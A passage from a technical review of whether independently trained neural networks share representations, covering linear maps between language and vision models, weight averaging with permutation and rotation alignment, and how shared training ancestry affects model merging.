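The rotation also mapped word vectors from language models into image models. Qwen3-VL is a language model with a vision encoder that turns a picture into a grid of vectors. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between two word vectors in a language model, such as "elephant" minus "dog", rotated it, and added it to the vectors for one half of a picture that showed a dog on each side. In 92% of such tests, Qwen3-VL-2B named the new object in that half only. It never did so when the rotation was fitted on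 shuffled words.

On whole pictures, the rotated vectors changed the named object in 87% of tests. Vectors from GloVe, a method that only counts which words occur together, did so in 51%. Such counts alone can therefore produce much of the effect, but far from all of it.

Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, so some agreement with language models is expected. Vision transformers trained only to sort ImageNet images into numbered classes are a cleaner case, because they are trained without any text. A rotation fitted on some class names raised the odds of a held-out class about twentyfold relative to the other classes. The effect was positive in both directions for all 437 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Measured in log-odds, it was only 23% of the effect of the vision model's own vector, and about two-thirds of it also went to closely related classes. The best linear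 map reached only 27%, so restricting the map to a rotation doesn't explain the shortfall.

The class directions of some vision models didn't match those of language models. When Murphy and Brostow attached a linear classifier to DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels, its class directions matched the language models' no better than directions from randomised blocks did.

### Why a rotation might be enough

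Roeder and colleagues' theorem guarantees only an invertible matrix, which could stretch the space in any way. Murphy and Brostow point out that normalization in transformers rules out most stretching within a single model. It rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before each block uses it (apart from learned weights that the next matrix can absorb).

Suppose activations are two-dimensional and normalization rescales them to length 1. If someone doubles the first coordinate everywhere, a matrix $T$ that compensates must turn each normalized old activation into the normalized new one. The activation $(1,0)$ becomes $(2,0)$, which normalizes back to $(1,0)$, and $(0,1)$ doesn't change, so $T$ has to be the identity. But $(1,1)$ becomes $(2,1)$, which normalizes to about $(0.89,\,0.45)$ instead of $(0.71,\,0.71)$, so no matrix works for all three activations. A matrix can compensate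 for a rotation, because rotations preserve length.

Murphy and Brostow prove that the only linear maps compatible with the most common kind of normalization are rotations combined with a single scaling factor. If two transformers differed only by a change of coordinates in the residual stream, the map between them would have to take this form.

That doesn't establish that independently trained transformers differ only by a change of coordinates. Murphy and Brostow also trained a small vision transformer without normalization layers, and the rotation still did about as well relative to the best linear map. They conjecture, in line with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models learn the same relations among concepts because the models learn from the same world, but they don't test this.

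### Directions and whole activations

A word's direction contains much less information than an activation. It is an average over many contexts, so it can represent "elephant" but not who is riding one in the current passage. Adding the direction also leaves the receiver's own activation in place, so the receiver keeps what it had already computed about the text. Zhang and Xin replaced the receiver's activations, so the translation had to supply all of that information.

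Activations and the directions that raise a word's score can need different maps. If $h_B=Mh_A$ translates activations exactly, then $v_B=(M^\top)^{-1}v_A$ translates the directions. For example, if $M$ doubles the first coordinate, the activation $(1,0)$ becomes $(2,0)$, but the direction $(1,0)$ becomes $(0.5,\,0)$, because moving one unit along that axis now changes the score half as much. The two maps are the same only if $M$ is a rotation. Murphy and Brostow found a rotation that nearly works for directions, which makes it a good first guess for activations, but they didn't use it to replace whole activations. In their closest experiment, they fitted a rotation on the average activation for each word. The steering effects of the rotated averages had a correlation of 0.81 with those of the receiving model's own averages.

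A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used affine maps between residual streams to move entire dictionaries from one model to another. One can map an activation from model B to model A, apply A's autoencoder, and map the result back.

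Because both translations are affine, they merge into the autoencoder's weights. Let A's autoencoder compute the features $f=\sigma(W_eh_A+b_e)$ and the reconstruction $W_df+b_d$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and let the two maps be $h_A=Ph_B+p$ and $h_B=Qh_A+q$. Substituting gives an autoencoder that works directly on B:

$$f=\sigma\big((W_eP)\,h_B+W_ep+b_e\big),\qquad \hat h_B=(QW_d)\,f+Qb_d+q.$$

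Chen and colleagues found that starting from a smaller model's transferred autoencoder can halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model. The transferred autoencoder therefore captures much of what the larger model represents, though it needs further training. They also transferred probes (linear classifiers that read a property from an activation) and steering vectors, and both recovered most of the originals' performance. Features for meaning transferred noticeably differently from features for text structure. The models in each pair came from the same family, so they had more in common than the models Murphy and Brostow paired.

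### Whether middle layers match

Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers and isn't evidence of shared reasoning. They base this on maps fitted at six depths between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, again tested on 100 MMLU questions:

| Depth of the mapped activations | Qwen → Llama | Llama → Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter, one half and three quarters | 0% | 0% |
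| Before the last block | 67% | 0% |
| After the last block | 70% | 58% |

Gorbett and Jana describe sending the mapped activations straight to the receiver's output head at every depth. Activations translated into the coordinates of Llama's layer 16 therefore skipped the 16 blocks that normally follow. An output head is trained on final-layer activations, and researchers who apply it to a model's own middle layers often have to fit a correction first. Llama's own layer-16 activations might also have scored 0%, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because the joined system produced fragments of rare words instead of letters. An output head given the wrong kind of input would be expected to do this, however good the translation.

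They also state that the middle-layer maps fitted the training pairs to machine precision. With over 1.5 million pairs and about 4,000 coordinates, least squares has hundreds of equations for every unknown, so the error of the fit could be that small only if the models were related by an exact linear map. The figure probably measures how accurately the computer solved the equations, not how well the middle layers match.

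Other experiments did find linear structure in the intermediate layers. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the network's depth, Gabriel and colleagues used least-squares maps to identify the right text with an average accuracy of 0.56 to 0.67, compared with about 0.82 at the final layer and 0.031 by chance. Rotations reached only 0.26 to 0.40. In the middle layers of the four transformers, two directions account for at least 98% of the variance, so a rotation fitted by squared error may align those two and leave the rest poorly aligned.

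Murphy and Brostow did run the receiver's later blocks in their experiments. Linear maps between word directions worked as well at 20% to 33% of the network's depth as halfway through, with side-effect correlations of 0.85 to 0.86. So the claim that compatibility begins only at the last layers is wrong for word directions. But the Jacobian lens finds directions by their effect on the output, so it would miss anything in the middle layers that has no consistent connection to a particular word, such as an intermediate step in an argument. Two models could store such things completely differently.

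It is still unknown whether a linear map can translate whole activations between independently trained language models. The two attempts to insert translated activations mostly failed, but both fitted the translator only to match activations, not to preserve what the receiver did next. Work on image models suggests that this choice matters a great deal. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, stitches between very different vision models lost accuracy at early layers when trained to match activations where the networks joined. Training them to match the receiver's activations just before its output made the same kinds of models reliably compatible. A fair test for language models would train an affine map this way between two unrelated models, run all of the receiver's remaining blocks, and measure how much worse the receiver predicts ordinary text.

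## Why averaging the weights of independent networks fails

Averaging needs a much closer match between two networks than stitching does. Stitching adds one matrix between the networks and leaves their weights unchanged, while averaging replaces every weight with its mean across the two networks. The mean is useful only if both weights serve the same function, so each hidden unit in every layer generally needs a counterpart in the same position in the other network.

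### Which maps can pass through a ReLU

Before averaging, one can try to rewrite network B in network A's coordinates. Suppose a matrix $M_\ell$ maps B's activations at layer $\ell$ to A's. With activations as rows, B's weight matrix $W_\ell$ becomes

$$W_\ell'=M_{\ell-1}^{-1}\,W_\ell\,M_\ell.$$

The first factor undoes the change at the layer below, and the last factor makes the change at this layer. But $M_\ell$ now acts before the ReLU function, although it describes activations that come after it. The rewritten network computes the same function as before only if the order makes no difference:

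$$\mathrm{ReLU}(zM_\ell)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\,M_\ell\quad\text{for every }z.$$

Godfrey and colleagues show that the only invertible matrices with this property reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. Using a different matrix on each side of the equation allows no others. For the sigmoid, an older alternative to ReLU, only the matrices that reorder the units have it.

A rotation fails because ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the rotation changes which values are negative. Suppose two inputs give a pair of units the values $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ before the ReLU. ReLU turns these into $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$. If both pairs are first rotated 45 degrees clockwise, they become about $(0,-1.41)$ and $(-1.41,0)$. ReLU then turns both into $(0,0)$, so no later matrix can separate the two inputs.

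Godfrey and colleagues took small image classifiers with an accuracy of about 87% and transformed the values entering one ReLU layer. They then froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The networks recovered much more of their accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

A stitch avoids the problem because its matrix acts after the sender's ReLU and feeds into the receiver's next layer. If one of the receiver's units corresponds to a mixture of three of the sender's, a stitch can compute that mixture, but reordering the sender's units cannot. Two networks' activations can therefore match exactly under a linear map at every layer even though their weights cannot be aligned for averaging.

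Averaging can also fail when the two networks' units are in the same order but have different scales. Suppose A computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with a hidden weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and B computes it with weights of 10 and 0.1. The averaged weights are 5.5 and 0.55. Their product is about 3, so the averaged network's output is about three times too large.

### The permutation conjecture

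Researchers measure how badly averaging fails with the loss barrier. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two networks with similar loss $\mathcal{L}$, the barrier is

$$\max_{0\leq\lambda\leq1}\mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big).$$

The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between two networks' weights, and it usually occurs near the midpoint. Two networks with almost no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity.

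In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in the order of hidden units explain the barriers between independent networks. If so, one could reorder the units of most trained networks so that no barrier remains between any two of them. According to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), Entezari and colleagues also proved a version of this for untrained two-layer networks with random weights.

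Finding the right order by trial is hopeless. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ equivalent orderings. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed three ways to search:

- Activation matching runs the same inputs through both networks and finds the permutation $P$ that minimises $\|XP-Y\|_F^2$ at each layer. This is a Procrustes fit restricted to permutations, and standard algorithms solve it exactly.
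- Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the orderings that make B's weights as close as possible to A's. Reordering one layer also changes the next layer's weight matrix, so the layers depend on one another and the exact problem is intractable. The algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, usually within minutes.
- The third method adjusts the permutation by gradient descent to reduce the loss of the averaged network. It gave the best results but took far more computation.

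With these methods, Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to remove the barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. The barrier fell gradually during training, so the match depends on what the networks learn. They also merged networks trained on separate datasets. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy.

The success depended on width, as a ResNet-20 had to be 32 times wider than usual. A barrier also remained between ImageNet networks. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report in *BUMP* that large barriers remain between ResNet-20s of ordinary or double width even after weight matching. By contrast, when Bansal and colleagues stitched pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, error increased by at most about 3 percentage points.

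Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed good solutions that no permutation can connect. Ordinary training doesn't find these solutions, so they don't contradict the conjecture. But they show that an architecture alone doesn't guarantee that solutions can be connected, and that something about gradient descent biases training toward ones that can.

### Averaged activations shrink

Even the best permutation pairs units that are only similar. In the first layer, both networks receive the same input, so each unit of the averaged network computes exactly the mean of the two original units before the ReLU. If those units have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the mean has variance

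$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2.$$

Averaging two units with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of that variance. The variance shrinks further with each layer, until late layers give nearly the same activations for every input. *REPAIR* (2022) identifies this variance collapse as a major cause of the loss barriers that remain after units are matched.

Its remedy is to rescale each unit of the averaged network before the ReLU, so that the unit's mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. Estimating these values takes only a few passes of training data through the networks, according to *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023). For an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correction reduced the barrier from 16% to 1.5%. Networks with layer normalization, which already rescales every activation, had fairly low barriers without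 the correction. This explains why Ainsworth and colleagues, who used layer normalization, got better results than earlier researchers.

*REPAIR* acknowledges that the corrected network no longer lies on the straight line between the two sets of weights. At practical widths and without layer normalization, such a correction seems necessary. The original conjecture, which allows only reordering, therefore doesn't hold for many ordinary networks.

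### More than two networks

The conjecture is also stronger than experiments on pairs can support. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that these experiments choose a new permutation for each pair. If all trained networks shared one low-loss region, a single permutation of each network's neurons would connect it to all the others. In the study's experiments, barriers among three networks fell as the networks got wider, which was the first evidence that such permutations may exist.

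Merging several networks is correspondingly harder. Ainsworth and colleagues' method for many networks repeatedly aligns one network with the mean of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that this mean is itself an average of networks that may not match yet, so it can be a very poor target. It proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, instead aligns all the networks with a common set of coordinates, so that going from A to B to C and back to A returns every unit to its place. (Copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually average well without any of these methods.)

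### Very wide networks average without matching

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged without reordering their units. Researchers had assumed for several years that width helped because a wide layer has more orderings to choose from. For VGG-11 classifiers 16 times wider than usual, plain averaging lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for averaging after weight matching. For ResNet-20s 32 times wider than usual, the losses were 2.7 and 5.1 points. Randomly shuffling one network's units before averaging did little harm.

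The units can't be matching in these cases. The two networks instead work side by side in different parts of the same layers. Suppose A computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with its first hidden unit and has zero weights on the second, while B uses only the second. The average has hidden weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and output weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. For positive $x$ its output is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12x+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12x=\tfrac12x,$$

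and doubling this gives the right answer. In a network with $L$ layers, the same argument gives

$$f_{\text{avg}}(x)=2^{-L}\big(f_A(x)+f_B(x)\big),$$

where each $f$ is a list of logits. The averaged network picks the same class as an ensemble, which runs both networks and adds their logits.

The small factor $2^{-L}$ doesn't change which class is most probable, but it makes the probabilities much too even, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues corrected this by multiplying all the logits by one number, fitted on a fifth of the test set. The loss barrier approached zero only with this correction.

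The formula holds exactly if multiplying each network's weights by the other network's activations gives zero, and if applying ReLU to the sum of the two signals gives the same result as applying it to each and then adding. Very wide networks come close to meeting these conditions because their weight matrices act on only a few directions. When Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training, the matrices acted on more directions and averaging failed again.

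### Permutations that keep two networks apart

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, turned this observation into a merging method for narrower networks. Instead of placing similar units together, they look for an order in which each network's weights respond as little as possible to the other's activations. For a layer with activations $a^A$ and $a^B$ (as columns) and next-layer weights $W^A$ and $W^B$, they choose the permutation $P$ that minimises the average of

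$$\|W^A P\,a^B\|^2+\|W^B P^\top a^A\|^2.$$

The table gives the test accuracy of the averaged networks:

| Networks | Originals | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Least interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, twice as wide, CIFAR-100 | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
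| ResNet-20, 32 times wider, CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

Keeping the networks apart worked better than matching them in all four cases. The difference was even larger for networks with different training data. In one test, two ResNet-20s had each learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Weight matching gave lower accuracy than plain averaging, presumably because few units had a real counterpart in the other network. Adding the weights in the least-interference order gave 83.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the originals.

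A low barrier is therefore poor evidence that two networks have the same features. The barrier can be low because their units match or because the networks barely interact, and in the second case they may have learned nothing in common. Ito and colleagues have tested the method only on image classifiers.

### The symmetries of a transformer

Reordering units is a small part of the freedom in a transformer. No ReLU acts on the residual stream itself, and normalization permits rotations, as Murphy and Brostow showed. If every activation $X$ in the stream becomes $XG$, where $G$ is a rotation, then a matrix $W$ that reads from the stream becomes $G^\top W$, and

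$$(XG)(G^\top W)=XW.$$

Every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied on the right by $G$. All blocks share the stream, so the same rotation must apply throughout the network, whereas a stitch can use a different matrix at each layer.

The other parts of a transformer allow these changes:

| Part | Changes that leave the function the same |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | One rotation and one scaling factor for all layers |
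| Attention heads in a layer | Reordering |
| Query and key matrices of one head | Any invertible matrix on one, undone in the other |
| Value and output matrices of one head | Any invertible matrix on one, undone in the other |
| Hidden units of a feed-forward layer | Reordering, and in some designs rescaling |

Each block contains attention heads, which gather information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which is an ordinary two-layer network. A head's query and key matrices determine which positions it uses, and its value and output matrices determine what information it copies. Some ways of encoding word order restrict the changes that can be made to the query and key matrices.

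Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used these symmetries to align small transformers that they had trained from scratch: vision transformers on CIFAR images, and language models of the GPT-2 design on books. They started from weight matching, with a Procrustes fit for the rotation. They then trained the rotation and the permutations by gradient descent. At each step they mixed the two networks in roughly equal parts, measured the mixture's loss on training data, and adjusted the alignment to reduce it. The table gives the loss barriers:

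| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The rotation mattered most. Learning adjusted it, mostly by angles of less than 45 degrees, but hardly changed the permutations that weight matching had found. The initial rotation had angles spread almost evenly around the full circle, so the two networks' residual coordinates had no visible relation before alignment, as one would expect of independently trained networks. A single rotation still brought them close together.

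Theus and colleagues also aligned vision transformers of widths 256 and 512 by embedding the narrower residual stream in the wider one. The loss rose for weighted averages near the smaller network, but not for those closer to the larger one.

### Scaling to billions of parameters

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied learned alignment to large public models. Their method works as follows:

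1. Absorb the adjustable weights of each normalization layer into the next matrix, so that the residual stream can rotate freely.
2. Use weight matching to find a first rotation and the orders of heads and feed-forward units. The orders then stay fixed.
3. Give each network its own trainable rotation and scaling factor for the stream, and trainable invertible matrices inside each attention head.
4. Pick a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, mix the transformed networks in that proportion, and compute the mixture's loss on a batch of data.
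5. Adjust the transformations of both networks by gradient descent to reduce that loss, and repeat.

A rotation has to stay a rotation while gradient descent changes it. Li and Shen ensure this by training a matrix $S$ with $S^\top=-S$ and computing

$$Q=(I+S)(I-S)^{-1},$$

which is always orthogonal. They also prove that transforming both networks gives no more freedom than transforming one, because only the relative transformation affects the loss. It does make training easier. The barrier between two Pythia-160M models was 0.27 when only one network moved and 0.18 when both did.

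Averaging weights requires models with the same architecture, dimensions and tokenizer. With different tokenizers, for example, row 500 of the output head would belong to one token in the first model and another token in the second, so their mean would be meaningless. A translator between activations has none of these requirements.

The language-model results below use text from Wikipedia. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better:

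| Pair | Raw barrier | After weight matching | After learned alignment | Perplexity of originals | Worst perplexity on the aligned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 | 71.3, 64.7 | 82.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 | 17.7, 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | not reported | 0.18 | 13.2, 13.0 | 15.7 |
| HuggingFaceFW 1.8B | 7.50 | not reported | 0.55 | 15.7, 15.0 | 26.7 |
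| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | not reported | 1.53 | 10.8, 11.6 | 51.8 |

Weight matching had removed most of the barrier between small vision transformers, but it barely helped here. Learned alignment removed most of the barrier in every pair. For ViT-Large, an image classifier, the barrier fell from 6.47 to 0.66. ImageNet accuracy stayed above 69% along the whole path between the two models, while averaging the weights without alignment gave 0.1%. The original models scored 86% and 83%.

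Size doesn't explain the poor result for OLMo-7B, because Pythia-6.9B is almost as large and its alignment took the same number of training steps. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and the course of training may matter. The two HuggingFaceFW models had entirely different training data, and their barrier was also higher than those of the larger Pythia pairs.

Each Pythia pair has one model trained on a large text collection and one trained on the same collection with duplicates removed. Li and Shen call the models independently trained but don't state whether they started from different random weights. If both started from the same weights, the low Pythia barriers are weaker evidence about unrelated networks. The small models of Theus and colleagues provide clearer evidence.

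### An alignment trained on the test domain

Learned alignment trains a map between two networks, even though its result is a single set of weights. For Pythia-160M, the rotation has about 295,000 trainable parameters, and the matrices inside the attention heads have about 1.2 million more. Li and Shen trained these parameters on roughly 400 million tokens of Wikipedia text and measured the barrier on other articles from the same collection.

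This probably makes the barriers look too low. The transformations can't change what either original model computes, but they do change the mixtures, so training can adapt the mixtures to Wikipedia. A mixture of 90% one Pythia-160M model and 10% another had a perplexity of 45, compared with 71 for the first model alone. For Pythia-1B, the corresponding figures were 13.0 and 17.7. The loss at the worst point on the path is higher than that of these adapted mixtures, rather than the original models, by about 0.6 for Pythia-160M and 0.5 for Pythia-1B.

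A small gain near the ends of the path can also occur without such training. Kiss and colleagues found one after weight matching in 50 pairs of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. At 16 times the usual width, mixing 10% of one network's weights into the other raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, so the second network contributes something useful. But accuracy fell further along the path towards the midpoint, and the gain was negligible at ordinary width. An effect this small is unlikely to explain a drop in perplexity from 71 to 45.

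The midpoint of the Pythia-1B path had a perplexity of 22.3, worse than both originals. The aligned models did much worse on tasks unrelated to the alignment data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three multiple-choice tests, one of everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and two of school science:

| Pythia-1B | PIQA | SciQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 84 | 57 |
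| Average without alignment | 54 | 36 | 29 |
| Average after learned alignment | 56 | 64 | 37 |

PIQA has two options per question, so guessing would score about 50%, and the merged model did only slightly better. Li and Shen think more alignment data would help. But the mixtures could also learn more from the text itself if they had more data, so a fair comparison would have to give the original models the same extra training.

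## What shared ancestry adds

Two copies of a network start with identical coordinates, so they need no map between them. Training them separately changes each copy differently, and after enough training they may no longer share coordinates. Shared ancestry is necessary for compatibility only if no fitted linear map can correct for that difference. The most useful experiments vary ancestry while keeping the architecture, data and training method the same.

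### Branching from a partly trained network

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies, and finished training the copies separately. The copies saw the images in different orders and with different random alterations. Frankle and colleagues then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. They counted a pair as connected if the error never rose more than 2 percentage points above the pair's mean. The table shows how much shared training each network needed:

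| Network | Images | Training completed before branching |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the copies shared only their random starting weights, every network except LeNet failed, and the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. A common random start is therefore not enough for averaging in most networks. (The ImageNet figures use test images. On training images, ResNet-50 needed longer, and Inception-v3 never met the standard at any branching point that Frankle and colleagues tried.)

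Copies that branch later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but trained each copy for a full run after branching, with the learning rate (the size of each training step) reset to its initial value. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones. The first few percent of training therefore seem to determine something that another full run doesn't undo.

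Frankle and colleagues also point out that curved paths of constant error connect ordinary vision networks even when they start from different random weights. When networks share their early training, error also stays constant along the straight path between them, which, unlike the curved paths, passes through the average of their weights.

Crisostomi describes a related finding about pruning. A large network can contain a "winning ticket", a small subset of its weights that reaches full accuracy when trained alone from its original starting values. Copies from the same start whose weights average well also have the same winning tickets. Which weights will matter may therefore already be determined by the time copies can be trained separately and still average well.

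### How far copies can drift

In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) trained one network at a constant learning rate and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained two copies of each checkpoint to completion with a falling learning rate and averaged the two copies' weights.

Averaging often improved accuracy in these pairs, and the improvement depended on how noisy the training was. Each training step estimates the best direction from a small batch of examples, so it contains a random error. Zhang and colleagues summarise the size of the resulting fluctuations as

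$$S=\frac{\eta}{B(1-\mu)},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the batch size and $\mu$ is the momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next. Cutting the batch from 256 images to 16 multiplies $S$ by 16. For ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-100, that change raised the median gain from almost nothing to about 1 percentage point. A learning rate of 0.2 gave a median gain of 1.2 points and a rate of 0.01 gave 0.2, though the separate networks scored about 75% in both cases. With still more noise the gain fell, and eventually averaging failed.

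Higher learning rates also lowered the CKA between the copies' activations just before the output, so the pairs that gained more from averaging had less similar activations. This makes sense if averaging helps only when the copies are close enough to mix but different enough for each to contribute something. With very little noise, the copies are nearly the same network, so averaging them gains little.

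The timing of the branch matters in the same way. Zhang and colleagues kept the total length of training fixed and found that the middle of the straight line performed worse than its ends when they branched early, but better when they branched later.

They also trained ResNet-18s from different random weights and reordered the units of one network by weight matching. A larger learning rate again made the path between the networks flatter. Training settings that gave larger gains from averaging branched pairs also tended to give better results for unrelated pairs, once reordering had given them the shared unit order that branched pairs inherit.

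The difference was clearer in language models. Averaging small branched models trained on simple stories lowered the loss. For small GPT-2-style models trained from different random weights on Wikipedia text, a larger learning rate reduced the loss barrier, but no mixture had a lower loss than the originals, even after learned alignment. The two experiments used different models and texts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

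A shared pretrained checkpoint doesn't guarantee that averaging will work. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of CLIP's image encoder on two collections of satellite and aerial photographs, then added both sets of weight changes to the original weights. Copies trained at the highest learning rate were the least compatible with the others. Fine-tuning can evidently remove the compatibility that comes from shared ancestry if it moves the weights far enough.

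### Joining branched networks without a translator

Besides having weights that can be averaged, branched networks can also use each other's activations. In *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined the activations inside averaged image classifiers. At nearly every layer, the averaged network's activations were approximately proportional to the mean of the two original networks' activations. Zhou and colleagues call this layerwise linear feature connectivity and found it wherever averaging worked, both in branched pairs and in independent pairs after reordering.

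A short calculation shows what this requires. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ hold the two networks' activations at one layer, with one column per input, and let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the weights of the next layer. If the averaged network's activations are the mean of $H_A$ and $H_B$, its next layer computes

$$\tfrac12(W_A+W_B)\cdot\tfrac12(H_A+H_B)=\tfrac14(W_AH_A+W_AH_B+W_BH_A+W_BH_B).$$

This equals the mean of what the two networks compute separately, $\tfrac12(W_AH_A+W_BH_B)$, exactly when

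$$(W_A-W_B)(H_A-H_B)=0.$$

The weights and activations may both differ, as long as multiplying the difference in activations by the difference in weights gives zero. Zhou and colleagues found that this condition nearly held in pairs of networks that averaged well, even though their weights and activations often differed significantly. The ReLU must also give nearly the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging, and it did.

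They then joined the lower layers of one branched network directly to the upper layers of the other, with no translator. The digit networks shared only their random start, and the CIFAR-10 networks had branched after 5 of 160 passes through the data. The table gives test error in percent:

| Network | The two originals | Joined, best cut | Joined, worst cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.9, 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
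| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.9, 7.1 | 6.9 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.7, 8.6 | 9.0 | 13.4 |

Zhou and colleagues say that the joined networks' error rates are close to those of the originals. This is true of about half the cuts in VGG-16, but joining the ResNets raised the error rate by 2 to 5 percentage points at every cut except the last.

Bansal and colleagues joined unrelated CIFAR-10 networks with affine maps, and the combined networks did about as well, adding at most 3 points of error, though the two studies trained their networks differently. One would expect this if shared ancestry only removes the need to fit a map between the networks.

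Zhou and colleagues tested direct joining only on branched pairs. For independent networks after reordering, they measured layerwise connectivity instead and found it in small fully connected networks and in a ResNet-20 made 32 times wider than usual. They left VGG networks out of this part because reordering couldn't make them average well.

### From a pretrained model to its fine-tuned copy

The usual way to produce related models is to fine-tune a pretrained one. O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025), in *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, used least squares to fit a matrix from one layer of a pretrained model to the last layer of its fine-tuned copy. They fitted the matrix on the fine-tuning task's training examples, applied it to test examples, and gave the result to the fine-tuned model's classifier. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on the pretrained model's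 last layer. The table gives the accuracy for RoBERTa-large, in percent:

| Task | Classes | Linear classifier | Mapped activations | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in tweets | 6 | 59 | 66 | 91 |
| Inference with misleading cues (HANS) | 2 | 81 | 97 | 100 |
| Types of grammatical contrast (BLiMP) | 67 | 66 | 75 | 83 |
| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 80 | 85 | 95 |
| Sentence entailment (SNLI) | 3 | 71 | 76 | 89 |
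| Flight enquiries (ATIS) | 18 | 89 | 96 | 98 |
| Banking enquiries | 77 | 64 | 83 | 92 |

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that linear relationships connect the layers of pretrained and fine-tuned models. Their comparison of the matrix with a linear classifier somewhat favours the matrix, because it could start from whichever layer gave the best result, while the classifier always used the last layer. Smith and colleagues' objection about class clusters also applies.

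The experiment also doesn't measure how far fine-tuning moves the coordinates. The matrix often maps an early or middle layer to the last one, so it has to replace several layers of computation as well as correct any change in coordinates. Comparing the same layer in both models, with and without a fitted map, would separate these effects. The results for text encoders with a common backbone come closer to such a test, because matching passages could be found almost every time using untranslated vectors.

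In the last two columns, the mapped activations scored 25 points below the fine-tuned model on the emotion task, even though the two models share a checkpoint and the matrix was fitted on data from that task. Fine-tuning apparently produced information that no linear map could read from a single layer of the original, so common ancestry doesn't make every pair of layers linearly compatible.

### A trait that passes through unrelated text

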